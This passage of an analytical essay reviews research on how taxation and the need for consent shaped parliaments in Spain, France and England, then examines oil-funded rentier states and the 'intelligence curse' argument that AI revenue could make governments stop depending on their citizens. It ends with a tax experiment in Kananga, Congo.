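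Silver also never covered the cost of Philip's wars. He spent it and borrowed more, so he still needed his taxpayers. Extra income makes a ruler independent only if his ambitions don't grow with it. A government with large AI revenues might likewise spend them on a military rivalry and go on taxing everyone else.

After the 1660s the Crown continued to ask for consent to the *millones*, but it asked each city council separately, which was easier than dealing with all of them together in Madrid. The king still depended on the cities, and their ruling families still got favours in return, but the cities no longer had an institution in which they could act together.

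### France and the Estates General

In 1302 the French king first called representatives from the whole kingdom to an assembly that became known as the Estates General. The Hundred Years' War with England gave this assembly a chance to gain power, because the Crown had no permanent taxes when the war began and soon needed enormous sums. In 1355 the Estates agreed to pay for the kingdom's defence if they could meet regularly, control the collection and spending of the money, and make nobles pay more than wealthy commoners. These terms were more ambitious than those the English Parliament was getting at the time. The agreement failed because the nobles did not comply.

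In 1356 the English captured King John II at Poitiers, and the Crown needed new taxes for his ransom. In 1439 the Estates General approved a large sum from the *taille*, a direct tax, for a reformed army. Charles VII kept levying the tax for the rest of his reign without calling the Estates General again, so he got the money he desperately needed without having to share power. By 1445 he had a permanent professional army, which drove the English out of nearly all of France.

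The political scientists Brenton Kenkel and Jack Paine offer an explanation in a formal model of war and parliaments. A ruler wants a tax from the elite to pay for defence. She can keep full power or grant a parliament, which gives the elite more control over disputed sources of wealth and makes it harder for her to misuse the tax. A landowning elite can refuse to pay, but it then risks losing its land to an invader. To illustrate why this danger matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that the country's wealth is 100, nobles hold 40 of it without a parliament and 50 with one, and the tax is 10. The table gives the nobles' expected wealth, which is what they hold multiplied by the chance that the country survives.

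| Chance of survival without tax | Chance with tax | No parliament, refuse | No parliament, pay | Parliament, refuse | Parliament, pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 28 | 25.5 | 35 | 34 |
| 50% | 65% | 20 | 19.5 | 25 | 26 |
| 30% | 50% | 12 | 15 | 15 | 20 |

When the danger is modest, the nobles do better by refusing to pay whether or not they get a parliament, so the ruler gains nothing by granting one. When the danger is greater, they pay only if they get one. The ruler grants it because half the country with a 65 per cent chance of survival is worth more to her than 60 per cent of it with a 50 per cent chance. When invasion is very likely, the nobles pay even without a parliament, and the ruler keeps her power. Kenkel and Paine think France was in this last position, because its nobles couldn't credibly refuse to fund the war while English armies were occupying the country.

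In the model, however, merchants with movable wealth leave, hide their wealth or protect it themselves if the danger is great enough, instead of paying for a hopeless defence. Kenkel and Paine give the example of the Hanseatic League, a group of trading towns around the Baltic and North Seas that defended their own trade because the German princes were too weak to protect it. English kings, by contrast, often wanted money for wars abroad, which landowners on an island could refuse to fund with little fear of invasion.

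So people who depend on the state to protect them from an immediate danger are in a weak position, even if the state needs their money to do it. It is easier to find examples that fit this theory than to test it, because nobody measured how likely invasion seemed to a French nobleman in 1439, and Kenkel and Paine applied the theory to cases whose outcomes they already knew.

The Estates General met only occasionally in the sixteenth century and not at all between 1614 and 1789. Louis XVI then recalled it because the Crown was running out of money and credit. Within weeks of meeting, the deputies of the commoners declared themselves a National Assembly. The recall fits the fiscal account well, although the deputies wanted more than a bargain over taxes.

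Some French provinces kept their own estates, which negotiated their taxes with the Crown. *When does local representation matter?* compares places inside and outside these provinces, including places near their borders. The right to consent to taxes made no substantial difference to living standards or economic growth. Unmeasured differences between the places may have affected this result, but it is consistent with the estates' narrow membership, since giving local notables a say over taxes would not necessarily make other people better off.

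### Distance, towns and war

The three countries differed in many ways, so several researchers have looked for patterns across more countries. Van Zanden and colleagues collected records of 32 parliaments and counted how many years each one met per century. A parliament that met every year scored 100. Activity rose in Spain, Portugal and France from the thirteenth to the fifteenth century and fell from the sixteenth. It rose in England, Sweden and the Netherlands after 1500. The Dutch Estates General met every year from 1572, while the Portuguese parliament met 14 times in the seventeenth century and never in the eighteenth.

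Van Zanden and colleagues then related parliamentary activity to the growth of individual cities, and found that cities tended to grow faster under active parliaments. They use the number of meetings as a rough measure of a parliament's influence. French kings, for example, weakened the Estates General by not calling it. But a parliament might also meet often because it keeps refusing what the king wants, or because he finds it easy to manage.

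Distance helps to explain which parliaments could meet often. *When Distance Mattered* (Stasavage 2010) uses data on European assemblies from 1250 to 1750 and finds that geographically compact states were much better able to sustain an active assembly. Deputies in a large kingdom might travel for weeks, at considerable expense, and the people who sent them had trouble finding out what they were doing. So part of the difference between Holland and Castile may have come from their size rather than from how badly their rulers needed money.

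Scott Abramson and Carles Boix, in *Endogenous Parliaments* (2019), question whether parliaments made cities grow. They used data on towns, manufacturing and parliaments across most of Europe over several centuries. In their account, some regions had more towns early on, and those towns developed networks of craftsmen who learned from one another and improved their techniques. Growth then produced urban groups rich enough to force a parliament or city council on the ruler. On this view, strong parliaments resulted mainly from economic power that townspeople already had. That would make parliaments more vulnerable to AI than if they had caused growth, because a shift of economic power to a few owners would remove their support.

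Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer (2022), in *How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments*, traced part of this process in 554 medieval English towns. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, many trading towns obtained Farm Grants, which let them collect the king's taxes and enforce the law in place of royal officials. Towns with these grants were much more likely than otherwise similar towns to be summoned directly to Parliament. They explain that the king had to negotiate with self-governing towns because he could no longer send his own men to collect an extra tax there.

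This is probably the best quantitative evidence for bargaining in the English case, because it compares towns under the same king and identifies what they controlled, which was the administration of the tax. The effects also lasted, as towns that had received the grants kept broader voting rights in later centuries, raised troops for Parliament against Charles I in 1642 and supported the reform of Parliament in 1832. The towns might still have differed in ways the data don't capture, such as how well organised their merchants were before the grants.

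War seems to have led to parliaments mostly where towns governed themselves. *Window of Opportunity* (2023), by Gary Cox, Mark Dincecco and Massimiliano Onorato, examines when medieval rulers called their first parliaments. It finds that war made a first parliament more likely only after a country's towns had gained the right to govern themselves, a change known as the communal revolution. Without self-governing towns, a king at war apparently had little reason to invite townspeople to a council. An earlier version of the study covered 37 monarchies and nearly 850 conflicts between 1000 and 1599.

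Cox and colleagues also followed 103 territories whose parliaments controlled taxes in 1500 while their rulers controlled spending. By 1789, 52 per cent had become absolutist, with the ruler in control of both, and only 9 per cent had parliaments that controlled both. In this later period, by contrast, recent wars were associated with the move to absolutism. Kenkel and Paine connect this with the rising cost of war and the spread of standing armies. Once a parliament had granted money for soldiers, the ruler could use them to collect taxes by force instead of asking for another grant.

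### Parliament as a duty

Boucoyannis thinks this whole line of research is wrong to start from weak kings. She argues that parliaments became the centre of government only where the king was strong enough to make people, especially the nobles, attend.

English nobles held their land from the king and had to attend Parliament when he summoned them. Anyone who stayed away without permission could face a penalty. Counties and towns received written orders to elect representatives and had to pay their expenses. For a knight, these could be double the daily wage for military service. For most of Parliament's first two centuries, a seat was more a burden than a prize. Parliament did not have to pass laws to stop outsiders from taking a county's or town's seats until the early 1400s.

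The king also insisted that representatives bring full powers to commit their communities. The idea came from Roman law, in which a person could appoint an agent to act for him in court and then had to accept the result. If a town's representative agreed to a tax, the townspeople couldn't claim afterwards that they had never consented. French and Castilian communities could often refuse to grant such powers and make their deputies come home to consult them. This gave communities more control over their deputies, but it meant that the central assembly could decide very little.

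Boucoyannis argues that even Magna Carta was a reaction to a strong state. King John had raised enormous sums from his barons for years before they rebelled in 1215. Only 2 of the charter's 63 articles concerned taxation, and later versions left them out. Most of the rest dealt with courts, property and administration. Her dataset of 317 English nobles between 1200 and 1350 also suggests that the Crown confiscated land from at least 44 per cent of them.

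The other half of the argument is that Parliament met regularly because of legal business, not taxation. Kings asked for taxes mostly when there was a war, which was too irregular to sustain an institution. Boucoyannis, in *Medieval Institutions*, reports that at most a third of meetings of the English Parliament and the French Estates General before 1350 dealt with taxation. In the two decades before the English Parliament took its mature form in 1295, the share was only 15 per cent. But people always had disputes about land and complaints about officials, and they petitioned Parliament, which was a high court as well as a council. The king could use these regular meetings to raise taxes when he needed them.

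In "No Taxation of Elites, No Representation", Boucoyannis argues that representation depended on taxing the nobles. English nobles paid taxes, so they had a reason to come to Parliament and organise against the king's demands, and they were powerful enough to resist him. According to Boucoyannis's *Kings as Judges* (2021), the French Estates General declined as nobles secured exemptions from taxation. Castilian nobles were exempt too, and the cities couldn't restrain the king on their own.

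Boucoyannis's theory also explains why people in countries with strong parliaments tended to pay more tax. In the 1290s England could match France in soldiers and money with less than a fifth of France's population. If parliaments had been a way for subjects to limit taxes, the English should have paid less than the French. Bargaining theorists can reply that people pay more willingly when they have consented, as Levi would expect, but Boucoyannis finds that English kings had this advantage in raising soldiers and money before Parliament existed.

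Boucoyannis's emphasis on strong kings also has weaknesses. The barons forced John to grant the charter just after he had lost a war in France, and the rebel leader Simon de Montfort helped establish elected county representatives while Henry III was weak. Boucoyannis treats these as brief interruptions that mattered only because strong kings came before and after them. She may be right, but this makes it hard to say what evidence would count against her theory. She compares 13 cases, mostly using historians' judgments of how strong each king was, and historians may have based those judgments partly on what later happened to his parliament.

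The two accounts are easier to combine if they explain different stages. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining can help an existing institution survive or extend its rights to more people. *Birth of Representative Institutions*, a study of the Crown of Aragon in north-eastern Spain, similarly found that keeping the peace and settling the succession mattered more than war and taxation in the early assemblies. War and taxation became crucial to the assemblies' power over the king after towns had gained representation. The same sequence appears in England. Compulsion and justice best explain why nobles and county knights were in Parliament, while bargaining explains why the king had to deal with self-governing towns and, later, why the Stuarts couldn't manage without taxes that Parliament controlled.

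Boucoyannis's theory is only slightly more reassuring about AI than the bargaining theory. People would still want courts to settle their disputes even if the government no longer needed their taxes, so that reason for public institutions would remain. But her theory also implies that a parliament weakens when the most powerful people have no tax burden to resist. If a state exempted AI owners from tax and replaced the lost revenue with its own AI income, its parliament would lose the support that each theory describes.

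### Rulers with their own officials

Some rulers never needed a parliament to collect taxes. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), Stasavage argues that ruling by consultation was common around the world and that the main alternative was a capable bureaucracy. To tax people without their help, a ruler has to know what they produce. Chinese emperors had officials who surveyed land and kept registers. By Stasavage's estimates, the Song dynasty collected roughly 10 per cent of national income in the eleventh century, and European kings around 1300 about 1 per cent. European kings had few officials of their own, so they turned to assemblies whose members knew what their districts could pay and could help collect it.

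When the Arabs conquered Iraq in the seventh century, they took over a Persian system of land taxes, along with its records and officials. Early Muslim communities had a tradition of consultation, but the caliphs had less need to consult once they had a bureaucracy that could tax one of the richest farming regions in the world. Stasavage thinks this inheritance helps to explain why no parliament developed there.

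Ali Ahmed and Stasavage tested the idea in *Origins of Early Democracy* (2020), using a standard anthropological sample of 186 societies. They expected councils to be more common where land quality varied a lot over short distances, because a ruler there would struggle to estimate what each farmer could pay. The data fitted this prediction and also suggested that bureaucracies could substitute for councils. These are correlations across very different societies, but they support the same mechanism as Levi's theory, in which consent is more valuable to a ruler when he can't easily see what people have.

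Stasavage and Boucoyannis seem to contradict each other because they describe different kinds of strength. Stasavage finds that strong administration makes parliaments unnecessary, while Boucoyannis finds that strong kings made them work. English kings could compel their most powerful subjects to serve, but had few paid officials to replace them. *Kings as Judges* notes that the English Crown conscripted large numbers of people to do legal work that salaried officials did in France. A king could order a knight to judge cases or attend Parliament, but he needed people like him to run the county. Song emperors had officials for this, so they needed local landowners much less.

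AI would strengthen governments in the way bureaucracy strengthened the Chinese state, because it could assess incomes and do officials' work without help from the people being taxed. Stasavage argues that it matters whether a strong assembly or a strong bureaucracy develops first. England also built an effective tax bureaucracy, including an excise service with thousands of trained officers in the eighteenth century, but by then Parliament was powerful enough to decide what taxes they collected. In China the bureaucracy came first, and there was no assembly that could take control of it.

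## States that live on oil, and the analogy with AI revenue

An emperor with enough officials could tax his subjects without consulting them. Some modern rulers barely need to tax their subjects at all, because they can sell oil instead. Writers on AI treat these states as the closest existing example of a government whose income doesn't depend on most of its people's work.

### Rentier states

In economics, a rent is income beyond what it takes to get something produced. If a barrel of oil costs $15 to produce and sells for $70, the remaining $55 is rent. In 1970 the economist Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, used "rentier state" for a country whose government receives substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). Beblawi added that the government must receive the money directly and that only a few people produce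 it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. Luciani contrasted states that allocate money from abroad with states that must raise money from production at home. He expected people who paid little or no tax to demand less say in government.

Research on individual countries gave this expectation mixed support. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) reviews much of it. Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. Laurie Brand found that when foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in Jordan in the 1980s, pressure for representation grew. But John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxation had ever led people in the Middle East to demand accountability. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but these had not turned into pressure for democracy.

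Ross grouped the explanations for oil's effect into three. In the rentier effect, a government with oil money keeps taxes low and spends generously, so people have less reason to demand a say, and it may also use the money to stop independent groups from forming. In the repression effect, people want democracy as much as people elsewhere, but the government can afford the police and soldiers to prevent it. The modernisation effect requires no government action. Economic growth usually moves people into skilled jobs, where they get used to thinking for themselves and gain some bargaining power, but a country can grow rich on oil while few of its people take such jobs.

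### What Ross measured

Ross tested whether oil hindered democracy in general, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 for complete autocracy to 10 for full democracy, and measured oil as the value of fuel exports divided by GDP. He took account of income, religion, membership of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. In a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45 per cent of GDP, oil alone lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits Beblawi's definition, since farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to private sellers.

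Ross also concluded that oil did more damage in poor countries than in rich ones. He imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. Its score would fall by 0.93 points if its income per head had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. Much of this difference arises because the field is larger relative to the poorer economy. The field adds $500 per person, so oil exports would be about 38 per cent of the poorer country's GDP and 6 per cent of the richer one's. The example therefore gives little reason to think a rich country could safely depend on such income, and AI might become a large part of even a rich economy.

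In a footnote to the article, Ross reports repeating the analysis with fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself at other times so that permanent differences between countries can't distort the result. Oil then no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Ross's tests of the three explanations were also inconclusive. Governments that got more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales tended to be more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Controlling for government spending reduced it by 7 per cent, and for military spending by 6 per cent. Countries with more people working in industry tended to be more democratic, but he found only weak evidence that oil kept people out of such jobs. Most of oil's apparent effect remained unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he allowed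 two or three years for taxes to have an effect, which is a problem for the idea that taxation gradually builds representative institutions.

### The dispute over two centuries of data

Countries differ in many ways that researchers can't measure, and something in a country's history might make it both undemocratic and reliant on oil. To address this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, collected data going back to 1800 and followed each country before and after its resource income grew. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or other minerals, 8 tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, 19 tended to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. In a larger analysis of 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

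Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to argue that the curse was real but recent. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the rents from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Before this, few governments had the kind of income that rentier state theory is about.

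The table gives the annual chance, in per cent, that a country would become a democracy. Andersen and Ross calculated it using two definitions of an oil producer, based on the yearly value of oil and gas produced per person.

| Period | Under $100 | Over $100 | Under $500 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

After 1980, the chance of becoming democratic barely changed in countries producing more than $100 of oil per person, but it more than doubled in the others, as dictatorships fell in Latin America, eastern Europe and Africa. Oil seems to have helped rulers survive a period in which many other dictators lost power. Haber and Menaldo were right that oil states on average became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress over the same period.

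Andersen and Ross also found the change after 1980 when they used fixed effects, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the starting date. With a 1980 start, an increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. With a 1984 start, the fall was 4.7 points. Choosing the date after seeing the data makes it easier to find an effect, although oil's overall effect was negative and statistically significant for every starting date they tried from 1982 to 1990.

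They are probably right that the years after the nationalisations are a better guide to governments living on rents than the whole period since 1800. But they admit they can't prove the nationalisations caused the change, because they lacked reliable data on when each government took control. Their result also comes mainly from one wave of democratisation that largely missed the Middle East, where many of the big producers are. The region might have missed it for reasons other than oil, such as foreign support for its monarchies.

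### Democracies with oil

These averages combine oil's effect on dictatorships with its effect on existing democracies. Andersen and Ross say that other studies find oil keeps autocracies from becoming democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of the research, also concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. The finding about existing democracies is more relevant to how AI revenue might change a democracy.

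Norway, already a stable and well-run democracy, found a large oil field in 1969. The Intelligence Curse quotes the economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to the country's finance ministry, on why Norway's experience may be hard to copy. He points to its low corruption, working legal system and media that scrutinised the government. About 30 per cent of state revenue now comes from oil. The government has saved much of this money in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

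Norwegian governments follow a guideline, adopted in 2001, to spend only about as much of the fund each year as it is expected to earn. They still pay for most public services with ordinary taxes, including a 25 per cent sales tax on most goods. Norway has therefore chosen to keep depending on its taxpayers despite its large oil income. Its example shows how a democracy can protect itself, but not what happens when a democratic government no longer needs ordinary people's taxes.

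Venezuela was also a democracy when it became a rentier state in the modern sense. It had held competitive elections since 1958, and it nationalised its oil industry in 1976. For years, oil money helped its main parties satisfy both business and workers. Support for them collapsed after oil income fell in the 1980s, and voters elected Hugo Chávez in 1998. High oil prices then helped pay for popular social programmes while he weakened the courts and other checks on his power. Oil arguably helped Venezuelan democracy last forty years as well as contributing to its end.

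Latin America as a whole doesn't fit the theory well. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Dunning argues that a government with oil has less need to tax the rich, who then have less to fear from democracy. Boix makes a similar argument about mobile capital, in which the rich accept democracy because it won't cost them much. AI revenue could have the same effect if it went to the state, but not if the rich owned the AI and a majority wanted to tax it.

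### Welfare without a vote in the Gulf

Rulers who don't need their people's taxes can still spend a lot on them. *Position* claims that most Venezuelans, Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty. This was close to true of Venezuela at the worst of its economic collapse. A 2021 survey led by the Andrés Bello Catholic University put about three-quarters of the population in extreme poverty. But the claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The United Nations Development Programme puts both in its highest category of human development, and life expectancy in each is close to 80. Some Saudis and Omanis are poor, but citizens get free public health care and schooling, and many have government jobs.

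Saudi and Omani citizens have far less political influence. The Saudi king appoints every member of the national consultative council, and the country has no legal political parties. Omanis elect one chamber of an advisory parliament, but the sultan can legislate without it.

Eibl and Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, explain the generosity of some oil states by the threat of revolt. They are as pessimistic as writers on AI, and expect that an oil-rich ruler who faces no threat will share the money with a small group and neglect everyone else. But when Sultan Qaboos overthrew his father in Oman in 1970, he faced a left-wing rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar. He fought the rebels with British and Iranian help, and also built roads, clinics and schools. Teodoro Obiang faced no comparable movement in Equatorial Guinea. In 2011, uprisings in other Arab countries similarly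 led the Saudi king to announce about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits.

Kuwait fits poorly with both rentier state theory and the view that Gulf rulers offer only welfare. Fuel exports were 46 per cent of its GDP in Ross's data, the second-highest figure in his list, yet it had by far the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf. Members questioned ministers and sometimes forced them out. Michael Herb argues in *The Wages of Oil* (2014) that the parliament originated in Kuwait's response to Iraq, which claimed the country as its territory in 1961. The emir wanted his people's support against the threat, and a constitution with an elected assembly followed in 1962. This resembles Tilly's account of concessions made under military pressure. In May 2024 a later emir suspended the parliament for up to four years.

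The Gulf states also separate economic usefulness from political standing unusually clearly. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work in private companies. They cannot vote, and the government can deport them. Citizens are much less necessary to the economy but receive far more from the state. If governments looked after people mainly because their work was valuable, foreign workers would be treated much better. Citizenship, family ties and the danger of unrest among citizens evidently matter more, at least while most of the government's money comes from oil.

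### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxpayers, workers or customers, and they can affect whether a government stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace most workers would be more like oil than like the steam engine. It takes enormous amounts of capital to develop, a few companies and states will control it, and those who live on the income won't need other people to produce it. Governments would then have little financial reason to pay for schools, and companies would have little reason to pay wages. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

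They consider the objection that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. They answer that parents may well want human teachers, but the government would no longer gain anything by funding schools. Another objection is that companies would have few customers if most people had no income. They reply that the owners of AI would still want things, such as territory, security, luxuries or a colony on Mars, and that companies could trade with each other to supply them.

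The claim about schools gives too much weight to the government's financial return. Most pensioners don't work, and no government expects to earn back what it pays them, yet OECD governments spend around 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and many workers expect to retire on the same terms. This is an example of the second reason in Drago and Laine's own account and could protect people without jobs as long as elections still decided who governed.

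Some of their evidence is also weak. They point out that the Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth over $24 trillion and that nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But they describe the minerals as untapped, and a government gets no revenue from minerals still in the ground. In the passage they quote, the World Bank attributes the country's troubles to a long history of conflict, political instability and authoritarian rule.

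Drago and Laine would treat it as a warning sign of the curse if governments began to rely on AI companies as heavily as some states rely on resources. In 2022, taxes on all companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country. Drago and Laine give the resource share as about 30 per cent in Norway, a third in the Congo and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Norway and the Congo have nearly the same share, so this measure can't distinguish a well-run democracy from one of the world's poorest countries.

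Norway is one of the exceptions that Drago and Laine discuss. They also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic avoided the harm. They therefore recommend, as a first remedy, that institutions be strong enough before the income arrives to keep it serving the public. Their second remedy is to keep the economy diverse and people productive within it. Saudi Arabia is trying to diversify, partly because it expects demand for oil to decline. Drago and Laine admit that AI, which can't run out in the same way, would give a government much less reason to diversify. Elsewhere in the series they recommend developing AI that helps people do their work instead of replacing them, spreading control of it widely and making institutions more democratic.

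"The Intelligence Curse" doesn't count the Gulf's response to unrest as a remedy, because a ruler who starts paying benefits out of fear can stop when the fear passes. AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt much less frightening to rulers. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks Oman's experience makes a generous AI-funded dictatorship likely. But the most pessimistic part of the argument then depends as much on AI's effect on force as on its effect on revenue.

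### How AI differs from oil

The first difference is ownership. In Andersen and Ross's account, oil became a problem for democracy when governments took the rents from private companies. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, currently own the leading AI systems, so AI is more like oil before the nationalisations. A government would have to tax these companies heavily, or take them over, to have an income like Kuwait's, and companies that kept most of the profits would have political influence themselves. A country without a leading AI company would buy AI from abroad, as an oil importer buys fuel, but it could still tax AI use. *Position* proposes a tax on what final customers pay for AI services, though a government that relied on it would need residents with money to spend.

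An oil field employs few people relative to the revenue it brings in, but a strike by those few can threaten a government. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut production sharply and helped to bring down the shah, whose country had been Mahdavy's example of a rentier state. When managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company stopped work in December 2002 to force Chávez out, output collapsed for weeks. Chávez stayed in power, dismissed about 18,000 of them and put the company under much closer control, but its production never fully recovered. AI also depends on scarce experts and on the people who maintain data centres, as well as on chips and electricity. A government that tried to live on AI revenue would depend on these workers at first. It would escape this dependence only if AI could design, build and repair its own successors and equipment.

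Oil gives a ruler money, but he still has to hire people with it. The sociologist Theda Skocpol notes that the shah spent much of Iran's oil wealth on the military. Its commanders declared the army neutral in February 1979, and his government fell the same day. President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea has long used Moroccan soldiers as bodyguards, which suggests how far a ruler with oil money may go to avoid relying on his own people, but he still has to rely on the foreign guards. AI could supply the income and also do the work of the soldiers, police and clerks whom an oil state has to pay. This is the strongest reason to expect AI to have worse effects than oil, but evidence from oil states can't show how bad those effects would be.

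AI income might be steadier than oil income. The price of oil fell from about $115 a barrel in June 2014 to under $30 in January 2016, and such falls can force rulers to ask more of their people. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15 per cent in 2020, without giving anyone a vote on it. Oman plans to introduce the Gulf monarchies' first personal income tax in 2028, for its highest earners. Jordan, by contrast, lost income from abroad in the 1980s and then held parliamentary elections in 1989. A government whose AI revenue never fell sharply would face this pressure less often. Drago and Laine point out that AI can't run out, but that doesn't guarantee a steady rent. Companies have to replace chips every few years, and if several offer similar systems, competition could push prices close to costs. Customers would then get most of the benefit, leaving much less rent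 for a government to live on.

Finally, most countries have little oil, and oil states earn their money by selling to them. The buyers' economies still run largely on human work, so people who do badly in an oil state can look for work abroad. Nearly 8 million Venezuelans have left their country, and many found work in Colombia, Peru or Spain. If AI did most of the work in every country, the rents would still have to come from somebody, and Drago and Laine say that AI owners and governments would increasingly trade among themselves. People whose own government neglected them could still leave, but employers abroad would have little use for them either.

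## Tests of whether taxation makes governments accountable

Oil states differ from other countries in so many ways that studying them can't isolate the effect of taxation on a government. Researchers have also studied taxation more directly, by comparing many countries, running experiments on taxpayers and examining data on local governments whose revenue changed.

These studies test two mechanisms. On the demand side, people who have to pay tax ask more of their government. They watch how it spends the money, complain about waste and turn against the officials responsible. On the supply side, a government that needs tax revenue offers people more, because unhappy taxpayers might pay less. Either can happen without the other. A government can ignore taxpayers who complain, and the ruler in Bates and Lien's model changes his policy when the tax base shrinks, even if nobody has complained.

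The AI argument is mostly about the supply side, since it concerns what governments would do once they no longer needed taxpayers. But the best experiments test the demand side, because researchers can randomise who gets a tax bill much more easily than where a government's revenue comes from.

### Comparisons between countries

In his 2004 article, Ross tested two versions of the claim, using data similar to those in his study of oil. In the first, governments come under pressure to democratise when they take a larger share of national income in tax. In the second, people object to paying more than they get back, so the pressure depends on how much the government taxes people relative to what it spends on them. He found support only for the second.

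This ratio of taxes to spending, which Ross treats as the price of government services, can change even if taxes don't. Suppose a government collects 20 per cent of national income in taxes and spends 25 per cent, with oil paying for the rest. If the oil money disappears and the government cuts its spending to 20 per cent, people pay the same tax for fewer services. They may then be angry about the cuts rather than the tax. A state with large AI revenues could keep the price close to zero for most people, which on Ross's account would give them little reason to demand a say. But his result is about what pushes undemocratic governments towards democracy, and it doesn't show that voters in a democracy would give up their elections because public services had become cheap.

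Reverse causation also complicates comparisons like this. An elected government may find it easier to raise taxes because people accept its right to do so, and its voters may want more spending on schools and pensions. Democracies would then have higher taxes even if taxation had never made any country democratic. Checking which came first helps only a little, since an economic crisis can both force a dictator to raise taxes and bring him down a few years later.

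International figures on government revenue also had large gaps, especially for poor countries, and often counted taxes paid by oil companies together with everyone else's, so a government funded by oil could appear to depend on ordinary taxpayers. Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal reexamined the question with a new dataset from the International Centre for Tax and Development, which combined several sources and separated revenue from natural resources wherever it could. They found that relying on non-tax revenue made countries less democratic, but described the evidence that lower taxation was the reason as only suggestive.

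Michael Herb objected in 2005 to the comparison most studies make. They hold income constant, so in effect they compare Saudi Arabia with an equally rich country that has no oil. But without oil Saudi Arabia would have been much poorer, and poor countries are less likely to be democracies. Herb estimated how rich the oil states would have been without their rents. Using those estimates, he found no consistent evidence that rents had made them less democratic overall.

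Herb's method would also give a more favourable estimate of AI's effect on democracy, because it would count AI's contribution to national income as good for democracy. That estimate may be too favourable if growth promotes democracy by moving people into skilled jobs, as in the modernisation effect, because AI could take over those jobs.

None of these studies can separate the two mechanisms, since a country's democracy score may rise because people demanded more or because the government offered more. Jeffrey Timmons came closer to testing the supply side by looking at who pays taxes and who benefits. Like Levi, he expected governments to provide what their taxpayers want. Using data on about 90 countries from 1975 to 1999, he found that governments protected property better where they taxed the rich more, and provided more basic public services where they taxed the poor more, through taxes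 on consumption. He found no evidence that democracy altered this pattern.

Reverse causation is possible here too. A government that protects property will have more rich people to tax, and one that wants to build clinics may introduce a sales tax to pay for them. But if Timmons is right, a state that got most of its taxes from AI owners would protect their property and have less reason to run clinics, even if it still held elections.

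### A first tax bill in Kananga

The most convincing evidence on the demand side comes from *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020), which studied the effects of collecting a property tax in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 the national government divided the country's provinces, and the provincial government in Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory. Its finance minister said that revenue fell by 40 per cent. The provincial government then decided to collect the property tax, which it had previously tried to enforce only on a few commercial properties.

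The government chose at random which neighbourhoods to tax in 2016 and which to tax later. Weigel's analysis covers 356 neighbourhoods. In the neighbourhoods taxed in 2016, collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly what a typical household earned in a day. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent.

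Early in 2017 the government held meetings where residents could question the finance minister and the head of the tax ministry. People could also fill in an anonymous evaluation of the government and take it to a locked box in the city centre. Weigel's team surveyed 2,913 property owners and recorded which of them took part.

| Action | Without the campaign | Increase due to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
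| Attended a meeting | 17% | 4.5 points |
| Submitted an evaluation | 9.9% | 2.4 points |
| Did at least one | 16% | 5.0 points |
| Did both | 3.5% | 2.7 points |

(The first row covers only the 1,934 people who were invited to a meeting before violence in the city put an end to them.)

The average participant gave up about a day's household income to take part, counting the motorcycle taxi and the time. The effect did not appear to fade over the period studied, which was eight months on average after the collectors' visit and thirteen at most.

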